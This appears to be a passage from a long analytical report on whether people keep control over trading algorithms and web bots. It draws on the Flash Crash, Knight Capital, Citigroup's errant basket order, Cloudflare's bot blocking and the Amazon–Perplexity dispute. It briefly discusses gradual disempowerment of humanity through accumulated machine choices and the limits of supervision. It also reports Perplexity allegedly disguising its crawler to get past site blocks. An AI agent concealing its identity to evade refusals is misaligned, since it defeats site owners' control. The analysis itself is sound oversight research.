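Many important outcomes don't have a price either. Someone weighing the choices of a news-ranking program would have to decide how much it matters which stories people read. People will disagree about those weights, but giving every choice the same weight is also a judgement, and usually a worse one.

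### When small choices add up

The most serious objection to weighting choices like this is that it could hide a real loss of control. Each choice looks trivial and every program has an owner who can switch it off, but the choices together might determine a great deal.

A large number of machine choices isn't enough to cause this. If 1,000 investors each make a $1,000,000 decision and use the same kind of software, the software makes 100,000 choices, but its share of the money is still 0.02%. The danger is greater where one human decision sets off far more machine choices. A person might install a news app once and then see 300 stories a day that software has picked, or about 110,000 a year. Even if each choice has a tiny effect, together they could outweigh the decision to install the app.

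The combined effect of many choices also depends on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose software makes a million choices, and each one moves some outcome by $2. If the directions are random and independent, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically around $2,000 (2 × √1,000,000). If they are all the same, the total is $2,000,000, a thousand times as much. Programs from different companies can push in the same direction if they share a design or a model, as when programs with similar stop-loss rules all sell during the same fall in prices.

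The test of asking what would change can also fail when programs behave alike. Suppose 100 programs all sell when a share price falls by 5%, and 60 of them selling would be enough to cause a crash. Changing any one program leaves 99 sellers and the same crash, so each program seems to have no power. Changing all of them together would prevent the crash. The test should therefore consider programs that are likely to behave alike as a group, as well as each one separately.

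Bales allows that many AI systems with narrow goals could each use a little power over people and together leave them unable to build good lives, or deprive humanity of its influence over civilisation, without any system aiming at that. But Bales leaves it to other work to examine how such systems would interact. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis depends on much the same accumulation of effects. Such accumulation is a plausible route to losing control, but no share of activity can show that it is happening, because machines could make 99% of choices whether the effects of those choices cancel out or add up.

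People can also keep formal authority over a program after losing real authority over it. A firm could pass three of the four tests on paper, with someone to set the program's aim, someone able to stop it and owners who keep the profits, even if nobody has understood or questioned its choices for years.

Fan-out makes this more likely. Suppose a supervisor can check 50 actions a day. If the software takes 100 actions, the supervisor can check half of them. If it takes 10,000, the supervisor can check only 0.5%, despite having the same right to overrule it. The more actions a machine takes for each human decision, the harder it is to check each one, so the thoroughness that Hobart treats as a reason not to worry about a high ratio of bots to humans can also make supervision harder. A rising share of activity may therefore be a good reason to examine supervision.

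People don't always need to check every action. An investor can judge 100 trades by comparing the average price paid with the average market price that day. This check takes about as much work for 10,000 trades as for 100. It works because a single number captures most of what the investor cares about.

Shopping through an agent is harder to supervise. The agent may show three offers that all look reasonable, and the user can reject any of them. But the user can't tell whether the agent left out a better one without repeating much of the search by hand.

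## Checking who directs trading algorithms and who can stop them

Trading is the easiest of the three activities to assess with the four tests, because regulators have reconstructed its worst failures almost second by second. Their reports describe what people had told the programs to do, what the programs did, and who or what stopped them.

### Who sets the aims

A program that slices up an investor's order has a narrow aim set by a person. A *Final Notice* (2024) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks in the UK, describes how this works at Citigroup. A trader enters what to sell and how much. An algorithm sets the size of each slice, for instance based on how much of each share usually trades at that time of day. A router then selects an exchange for each slice.

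Staff also set the limits within which the algorithm works. One control at Citigroup suspended trading in a share if its price moved by a set percentage. A trading desk raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when Covid was making prices jump. Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years, by which time those conditions no longer applied.

An HFT program makes more of the decisions itself. A market maker's program, for example, sets its own prices and can trade thousands of times a day without a person choosing what to buy or sell. The firm still decides how much risk the program may take, and these limits seem to show up in trading records. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied four days of trading in May 2010 in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. They classed 16 very active accounts as HFT.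 On the first three days, these accounts made about 34% of the trading volume, yet together they never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, worth roughly $200 million. This steady ceiling suggests that the firms had capped their programs' positions, although trading records can't show who chose it.

Before an algorithm starts trading, EU law requires the investment firm to test it and a person designated by senior management to authorise its use. This establishes who has formal authority over the algorithm, but doesn't guarantee that the person understands it.

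### Who keeps the proceeds and votes the shares

High-frequency trading (HFT) firms keep their programs' profits and bear their losses, but hold only small positions overnight. The accounts that Kirilenko and colleagues classified as HFT ended the day with net positions averaging no more than 5% of what they had traded, though this is partly true by definition because the researchers used this measure to select the accounts.

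Trading firms that hold few shares overnight have few votes on directors, mergers and executive pay, because those votes belong to whoever owns the shares on a set date. A firm that buys and sells a million shares in a day and finishes with none has no votes, however much of the market's trading it does.

Most of the owners are people, or institutions that invest for them. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58% of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. When people own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually casts the votes. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that three managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies. Individuals who own shares directly use only about 30% of their votes, according to Broadridge, which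 processes votes for US brokers.

Many savers have little say over the companies they own. They have lost influence to fund managers, some of whom now use AI tools to help them vote, rather than to the programs that do most of the trading.

### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The SEC told Congress soon afterwards that the Dow Jones index had fallen to 9.16% below the previous day's close at its lowest point, and that more than half of that fall came in five minutes.

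That September, the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, published a joint report on what people now call the Flash Crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises it. The main trigger was a sale by a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Fears about European government debt had already pushed prices down that day when, at 2:32 p.m., the company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

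The company instructed the program to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the joint report that Kirilenko and colleagues quote.

Tying sales to volume makes sense when high volume means there are many buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume will sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then double the volume by trading among themselves, the algorithm will sell 18,000, even though no one new wants to hold the contracts.

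Something like this happened on 6 May. HFT firms at first bought some of the contracts and built up a position of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, while trading nearly 140,000 in all. The fund company's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. HFT firms then began to buy contracts from one another and resell them, which the regulators compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

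HFT firms therefore made up half the activity at the worst moment but bought almost none of the contracts that others were trying to sell. By then, offers to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

Over the whole day, though, HFT's share of E-mini volume was lower than usual, at about 29%, so anyone watching the daily share for signs of trouble would have seen it fall. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that, second by second, HFT firms responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before. Their programs could still make the crash worse because getting rid of contracts quickly was part of their normal behaviour.

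An automatic pause ended the fall in E-minis. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where they trade, had software that checked whether a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price down by more than six index points, or about half a percent. The software detected this at 2:45:28 and halted trading for five seconds. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through (IFM 2011). An auction then set a new starting price, and the E-mini began to recover.

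The pause probably helped, since the E-mini hit its low for the day just as the pause began. But five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is going on. People at the exchange had made the important decision earlier, when they chose to have trading stop under those conditions.

The pause also applied only to the exchange's own market, and many individual shares kept falling after it. Some trading firms' systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving strangely. Staff then had to judge whether the data were wrong, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been some catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms traded less or stopped altogether. With few real offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that market makers had never expected to use, so shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000.

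Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades that evening. People could therefore undo what the machines had done, but the cutoff was crude. An investor whose shares sold at 55% below the earlier price did not get them back.

CME disputed the regulators' emphasis on one seller. In a reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes, CME pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume traded while the program ran. It called the orders legitimate hedging.

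The 1.3% figure understates the sale's importance because it compares a lasting sale with a total that includes many contracts traders bought and resold within seconds. A better comparison is with how much HFT firms and other market makers were willing to hold. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell.

CME has a stronger case on timing. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and kept selling until 2:51. If it sold the other 40,000 in the last six minutes, it was selling about two and a half times as fast while prices were recovering. If so, heavy selling was not enough to cause a crash when buyers were present. Other investors were selling too. Among investors building or cutting longer-term positions, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while buyers bought only about 50,000.

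Within the previous year, the same fund company had used a mixture of people and algorithms to make a sale of similar size over five hours, without causing a crash. The market was calmer on that earlier day, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the program's instructions mattered a great deal. A price limit would have made the program stop selling into a collapsing market, and people chose to leave it out.

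### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading, did something that nobody at the firm wanted.

Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on 1 August 2012. In late July a technician installed new code on the servers that sent out customers' orders but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, so the switch started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

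Power Peg was designed to send small orders until it had filled a customer's larger one. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and had not retested what was left. Without the count, the server could not detect when the larger order had been filled and stop sending more.

That morning, 212 ordinary customer orders reached the faulty server. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

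From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30, because Knight had not designed such messages as alerts and staff didn't usually read them.

Senior staff noticed strange positions building up when trading began. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so the person watching had to memorize them.

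Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse because the switch then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The event ended only when Knight stopped sending the orders.

The controls that failed were basic. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. A check comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it might have caught the problem within moments.

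Knight's staff had the right and every reason to switch off their own servers throughout, but they had no quick way to learn which ones to switch off. The firm's shareholders bore the cost, and Knight's parent company merged with a rival trading firm, GETCO, the following year.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box instead of the value box. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

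The trader checked the value of the order in one field on the screen. That field was supposed to show the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, close enough to the expected number for the trader to go ahead. Other fields showed the correct total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could click past most of them without reading them. The warning about the total value was at the bottom, and because the price feed was missing, it showed only that the system couldn't calculate the figure.

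The software had a "hard block", which a trader can't override, on orders above $2 billion in a single company's shares. According to the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket and let $189 billion through to a trading algorithm. (The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the second figure at $196 billion.) Further controls at that stage suspended 242 of the 284 remaining orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and several European indices had briefly dropped.

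The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one for about nine years.

The human monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched the algorithm was on leave, and the person covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Staff on the same desk searched newswires to find out why prices were falling, unaware that their own bank was selling. Another team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts it received. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, about 20 minutes after it was over.

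The trader found the mistake. The order went in at about 8:56. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk screen to check something else, saw a large and growing negative position, and went back to the order. After several attempts, the trader cancelled it at 9:10:30. About 14 minutes passed between the mistake and the cancellation, and for about the first 11 nobody knew about the mistake.

The trader made the error, and automated systems limited the damage. The controls stopped or suspended most of the basket, and the algorithm had instructions to spread its sales over the rest of the day. If it had sold as quickly as it could, it could have done far more damage in 14 minutes. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended, and the two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

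### The means of stopping an algorithm

In the US, brokers are the first check on trading algorithms. The SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. The broker's systems must block orders that would put a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule.

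Knight is a useful test of the rule because most of the rule's requirements had been in force for a year when Knight's servers went wrong. Knight had reviewed its controls and decided that they complied, without considering what would happen if the order-sending system malfunctioned. Its chief executive then signed a certificate confirming only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice that the wording was wrong. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. It had already lost $460 million, and that loss was probably a stronger lesson for other firms than the penalty.

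Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares when prices move sharply. Within two weeks of the Flash Crash, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator had proposed five-minute pauses, according to the SEC. From June 2010, trading in an S&P 500 share would pause if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

Price bands have since replaced those pauses. Exchanges now prevent trades outside a moving range around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the range is 5% either way for most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. A band would have prevented the penny trades of May 2010, whereas a pause that begins after a 10% move can come too late to stop the first few orders.

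Market-wide circuit breakers stop all US share trading when prices fall far enough. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010 because the Dow fell by less than 10%, which was then the first threshold. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The first two stop trading for 15 minutes, unless it is nearly the end of the day, and the third stops it until the next day.

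The 7% breaker went off on four days in March 2020, the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index still finished about 12% down. The breaker did its job of giving people time to think, but after the 15-minute halt investors still had good reasons to sell because of the pandemic. A circuit breaker gives people back control over whether trading continues, but it can't make investors want to buy.

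In the EU, every firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange. The firm must also test its algorithms, check that its systems can cope with twice their recent peak load, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU.

The Citigroup case suggests that the monitoring duty matters at least as much as the kill function. About ten and a half of the 14 minutes passed before anyone noticed the problem. The trader then took about three and a half minutes to cancel the order, which is slow for an emergency stop.

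### When the algorithm does what its owner wants

These controls do little against a program that works exactly as its owner intends but harms other people. In its case against Jane Street, a large US trading firm, India alleges this kind of harm.

India's markets regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, in its *Interim Order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street Group* (2025), dated 3 July. SEBI alleged that the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed the index up, while using options to place much larger bets that the index would fall. The firm then allegedly sold the shares and futures. SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and moved to seize 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) of allegedly unlawful gains. Fortune (2025) reported that Jane Street had made $4.3 billion from trading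 in India in a little over two years.

Jane Street denies manipulation (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It also argues that earlier investigations by SEBI and India's National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, September 2026).

SEBI lifted the trading bar on Jane Street after the firm put the disputed money into an escrow account. Jane Street then asked a tribunal to make SEBI hand over detailed order logs. SEBI's lawyers called the amount of data "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal heard that SEBI was still investigating, and it reserved its decision on the logs, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).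 More than 15 months after the order, there was still no ruling on whether Jane Street had manipulated anything.

If the allegation is true, people at Jane Street had full control of their algorithms and used it to take money from other traders. If it is false, the regulator, SEBI, mistakenly shut the firm out of a huge market. Either way, the dispute is between groups of people, and SEBI could stop the firm's programs in India with a written order. But the case also shows a limit to human override, because it can take years to decide whether a profitable strategy is fair, even though an exchange can pause a falling market in seconds.

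### How much control people have regained

On this evidence, people control trading algorithms most of the time. In the Flash Crash, the Knight failure and the Citigroup error, they lost control for between a few minutes and 45 minutes. The damage was large but limited, and people were able to cancel trades, fine the firms and change the rules.

The main reason for caution is that safeguards tend to come after the accident they would have prevented. Single-share trading pauses came after the Flash Crash, and Citigroup cut its $2 billion limit on a single company's shares to $250 million after the 2022 error. Adding safeguards after each failure works if the failures are small enough to survive and different enough that people learn something from each one. It offers much less protection against a very large first failure.

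Firms also often ignore small warnings. People at both Knight and Citigroup had the authority and information to act before the firms' larger failures, but didn't. In October 2011, ten months before its collapse, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks accidentally traded on test data. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders. Citigroup had a smaller trading incident in 2018, and the Prudential Regulation Authority repeatedly criticised its controls in the four years before the 2022 error.

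Another concern is that people now depend on machines to control other machines. Nobody could have stopped the E-mini's fall by hand in the time available. This dependence needn't mean a loss of control, because people can understand, test and change a rule such as "halt if the price is about to fall by more than six points". That would be different if the rules became too complicated for the people responsible to predict their effects.

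The safeguards are also much better at catching one firm's runaway program than at catching problems that arise between many firms whose programs each work properly, for instance because the programs use similar models. The Flash Crash was partly a problem between firms, and a rule for the whole E-mini market stopped it rather than any firm's own controls.

### Individuals with home-made algorithms

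Until recently, anyone who wanted a trading algorithm had to know how to program or pay someone who did. AI models can now write one from a plain-English description, and many brokers let customers connect their own software. The people running such programs may have no risk department or second technician, and may not understand how the code works.

Some safeguards apply even to individuals who run home-made trading programs. Price bands and circuit breakers cover every order on an exchange. The US market access rule covers brokers' customers as well as brokers, so a home-made program that tried to buy a billion dollars' worth of shares would hit its owner's credit limit. An individual with a $5,000 account therefore couldn't easily repeat Knight Capital's error on the same scale.

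The lack of required testing is a bigger gap. The EU's testing and monitoring duties fall on investment firms, and generally not on a private person using an ordinary broker. The US rule requires brokers to screen orders, but nobody has to check whether the customer's program works as the customer expects. If the program has a fault like Power Peg's, the broker's limits may prevent a market disaster but still let the owner lose everything in the account.

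India has gone further with rules that SEBI announced in 2025. Orders from individuals' algorithms must carry an identifying tag, and anyone whose self-written algorithm sends orders above a certain speed must register it with an exchange through their broker. These rules let the exchange find and switch off a particular algorithm, but they don't ensure that its owner understands it.

Limits on each customer also do little about many customers acting at once. If 100,000 people ask the same AI model for a trading program and get similar code, a fall in prices could lead each program to sell $5,000 of the same shares. Every order would pass its broker's checks, but together the orders would total $500 million. The price band would probably be the first safeguard to react, after the fall had begun.

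One person can also do harm on purpose. Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from a family home in west London, using software that programmers had customised to Sarao's instructions. The software placed large sell orders that Sarao intended to cancel, to make other traders think prices were about to fall. Sarao was doing this on the day of the Flash Crash. US authorities argued that it contributed to the crash, though how much is disputed. They brought charges in 2015, almost five years after the crash, and Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016.

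## Checking who directs web bots and whether sites can refuse them

A trading program reaches the market through a broker and an exchange, and either can stop it. The web has no shared gatekeeper like these. Anyone can run a bot without registering it, so each website has to decide which bots to admit and find a way to block the rest.

### Who the bots work for

The company or person running a bot normally sets its aim. Search and AI companies send crawlers to collect pages, shoppers ask agents to find shoes, and thieves run scripts that try stolen passwords. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried 11 times to add payment cards to an account and six times to pay, then turned to loyalty points when the cards failed. Thieves test stolen cards in a similar way. An agent shopping for a legitimate customer would open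 many of the same pages, so a site can't easily work out a bot's aim from its traffic.

HUMAN sells protection against bots and sees the traffic on its customers' sites. In 2025, OpenAI's bots generated about 69% of the AI-driven traffic there, Meta's 16% and Anthropic's 11%.

If three companies run 96% of this traffic, people at those companies could redirect or stop nearly all of it. That is evidence of concentrated human control rather than control by machines. This may not reassure website owners, who have no say in how OpenAI runs its crawlers.

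Users, as well as the companies, set some of the bots' aims. Nearly half of OpenAI's traffic came from ChatGPT-User, a bot that opens pages when people ask ChatGPT questions. The AI model chooses which pages to open, and that choice could change the answer, so these visits leave more decisions to AI than those of a crawler that copies whatever it can reach.

OpenAI's lead also depends on leaving out Googlebot. HUMAN attributes only 1.4% of AI-driven traffic to Google, and its list of bots doesn't include Googlebot. In Cloudflare's figures for 2025, Googlebot made slightly more page requests than all other AI bots combined, so including it would probably put Google first. A few companies' bots generate most of the traffic whether or not Googlebot is included.

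HUMAN identifies operators partly by the names bots give, and some of those names are false. It found that "a significant portion" of requests labelled as coming from the ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Figures from DataDome, another security firm, suggest a smaller problem. According to TechIntelPro's *DataDome Report Finds Most Organizations Flying Blind* (2026), DataDome caught 16.4 million requests impersonating Meta's bot and 7.9 million impersonating ChatGPT-User. Together, these were equal to about 0.3% of the 7.9 billion AI agent requests it recorded in January and February 2026. DataDome can count only the impostors it catches, but at that level they would hardly affect the operators' shares.

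### What agents do when they arrive

On the sites that HUMAN protects, 77% of agents' activity in 2025 was on product and search pages. Another 8.8% was on account pages, 5% on login pages and 2.3% on checkout pages. HUMAN treats the checkout visits as purchases made without direct human involvement. But an agent can visit a checkout page without buying anything, and if it does buy something, its user may have approved the purchase first.

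The 2.3% figure also doesn't show that agents rarely buy. Agents opened about 33 product and search pages for every checkout page. If an agent typically opens 33 such pages per errand, nearly every errand could end at the checkout, but if it opens three, only about one errand in 11 does.

HUMAN also measured the 7,851% growth in agent traffic that Osmonbekov reported. That is about an 80-fold increase, but HUMAN points out that it started from a very low base. Agents made up roughly 0.6% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, or 6,000 requests in every million, which implies about 75 requests on the same scale the year before.

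The table shows how much agents added to AI traffic during 2025, calculated from HUMAN's monthly figures, with all AI-driven traffic in January set at 100. Scrapers here are bots that fetch current information for AI products, for instance to answer a user's question.

| | January 2025 | December 2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | 90 | 212 | 65% |
| Scrapers | 10 | 69 | 32% |
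| Agents | close to 0 | 5 | 3% |

Agents grew fastest but accounted for only about 3% of the extra traffic. The training figures are probably too high, because HUMAN seems to count some search bots as training crawlers. It puts training crawlers at 67.5% of AI-driven traffic for the year, but its figures for individual bots add up to that only if OpenAI's search bot is included, and to about 48% if it isn't.

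Growth of 7,851% a year is about 44% a month. More recent growth has been much slower. HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) reports that agent traffic rose 14.8% in June 2026, which it calls substantial, and then fell in July.

### How a site refuses a bot or charges it

The simplest way for a site to refuse a bot is to publish a file called robots.txt, which asks named bots to stay away from the whole site or from certain pages. A cooperative crawler reads this file before it fetches anything else. The file can't identify a crawler or stop one that ignores it, as Cloudflare concedes in a post quoted in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026).

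Many sites hadn't asked bots to stay out. Daniliants' *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a set of notes on Cloudflare data from 2025, reports that 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. Fewer than one in ten of those domains asked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to stay out.

Blocking is stronger because it doesn't depend on the bot operator's cooperation. When a network such as Cloudflare recognises an unwanted bot, it returns an error instead of the page. Daniliants notes that traffic from Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell 71% in a year after Cloudflare introduced a one-click block that over a million customers switched on. The block may well have contributed, though ByteDance could also have cut its crawling for other reasons or done some of it under another name.

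To block some bots and admit others, the network has to identify them. A bot's operator can sign each request with a secret key, and the network checks the signature against a matching public key that the operator has published. An impostor can copy the bot's name but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

A signature shows which company sent a request, but not whom the company was acting for. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, Lee and Becker point out that one platform may run bots for thousands of customers, and a site may trust the platform but not all of its customers. They propose that each request also name the operator behind it, but accept that this may not work for people who need to stay anonymous. If sites admitted only identified visitors, they would gain control over bots, but people who want privacy would have to identify themselves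 or be shut out.

A site that can identify bots can also charge them. The web's technical standards have long included a response code, 402, that means "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. Limy's *AI search just got a price tag* describes how a newer payment system, x402, uses the code:

1. The bot requests a page.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price.
3. The bot pays and repeats the request, with proof of payment attached.
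4. The server sends the page.

Cloudflare started a similar system for crawlers in July 2025. It charged the crawler's operator and passed the money to the publisher, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare* (2025), so that small publishers didn't have to negotiate with each AI company. A crawler whose operator hadn't signed up was effectively blocked, because it received a price instead of the page.

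Charging per page could reduce fan-out, the number of pages an agent opens for each errand. Suppose every site charged a tenth of a cent per page. An errand that took five pages would cost the user half a cent, and one that took 5,000 would cost $5. Many users would then prefer a less thorough agent, and bots' share of traffic would fall even if people delegated as many errands as before.

Cloudflare has since begun to move away from charging for each visit. Its *Making AI search smarter* describes a shift "From Pay Per Crawl to Pay Per Use", in which a publisher earns money when an AI service uses its page in an answer. This ties payment more closely to the value of the content, but the publisher must rely on someone else's record of which pages the service used.

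### Cloudflare's new defaults

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, for sites newly joining its network, it would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with ads but still admit search crawlers. Lee and Becker explain that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page, and that search crawling is the kind most likely to send visitors to the site.

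More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings for bots affect many sites. Site owners can change the defaults, but those who don't are following a choice made by Cloudflare's staff. The settings give people more control over bots, but one company holds much of it.

Cloudflare also planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to crawlers that gather pages for both search and AI training. A site that refused training would then have blocked Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers, and could have disappeared from those companies' search results. Cloudflare dropped the plan on the day it was due to take effect and offered a new setting instead. This setting blocks training-only crawlers, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. It lets the three mixed crawlers in and uses robots.txt to ask their operators not to train on the pages.

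A site can keep OpenAI's training crawler out, but it has to trust Google not to train on what Googlebot collects. *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honour requests not to train on a site's content, and that Microsoft's Bing doesn't yet support the new rule. Rijo reports that Microsoft aims to support it in early 2027.

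The early figures describe sites' settings rather than any change in crawling. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, while fewer than 1% refuse search crawlers. The bot share of traffic may not show whether the blocks work, because Cloudflare's traffic totals appear to include requests that it then blocks. A crawler's share could stay the same even if all its requests were blocked.

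### What refusal costs and who gains from crawling

The gap between 17% and 1% probably exists because a site that disappears from Google loses many of its readers. The right to refuse Googlebot is therefore of little practical use to sites.

Refusing AI crawlers may also reduce a site's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared traffic changes at news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt with those at publishers that didn't. They estimated that blocking reduced visits to large publishers by 23.1%. Some of the lost visits may have come from the bots themselves, but the estimated loss of human readers was still about 14%. Publishers chose whether and when to block, so those that did may have been about to lose traffic anyway. Even if the true loss was half as large, it would still be substantial.

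Publishers originally accepted crawlers because search engines sent them readers in return. AI companies send far fewer readers for each page they crawl. The crawl-to-referral ratio measures this as the number of pages a company's bots fetch for each visitor it sends back. Daniliants gives Cloudflare's 2025 ratios as about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic.

These ratios suggest that AI companies gain far more from the exchange than publishers do, but the ratios are rough. Visits that start in a phone app often carry no record of where they came from, so some visitors sent by chatbots may not be counted. The ratio also rises when a crawler fetches the same page again, even if the publisher gets as many readers as before. And it leaves out benefits to other people, such as users who get a good answer without visiting five websites.

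Companies and people also keep the proceeds. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT's subscribers, and GPTBot has no account that could receive it. A ratio of 1,700 is a reason to worry about how OpenAI and publishers divide the value of an article, but it is not evidence that the crawler has gained power of its own.

### Bots that come in anyway

Sites have more trouble refusing bots that hide their identity. In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files disallowed all bots, and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents. It said that when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from software posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that it was fetching pages to answer users' questions, not crawling the web to build a collection.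 It also said Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's.

The first part of Perplexity's reply raises the fair question of whether a site that lets a person open a page in Chrome should be able to stop that person from sending an assistant instead. Perplexity might therefore be entitled to visit the page, but that doesn't justify concealing who is visiting.

Amazon took a similar dispute to court. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under US and Californian computer-fraud laws, and in March 2026 a district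 court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

Perplexity appealed, arguing that an agent shopping for someone acts no differently from a person using a web browser, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on how computer-fraud law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

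The decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The assistant can't work wholly on its own. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help.

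This fits the test of who sets the aim, because the user tells the assistant what to look for. It doesn't show how much the user decides after that, since the assistant may rule out most of the options before the user sees any.

The ruling makes it harder for sites to use computer-fraud law against agents like Comet's, but Amazon can still block any agent it can recognise. The court limited its decision to the facts of the case and set no general principles for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

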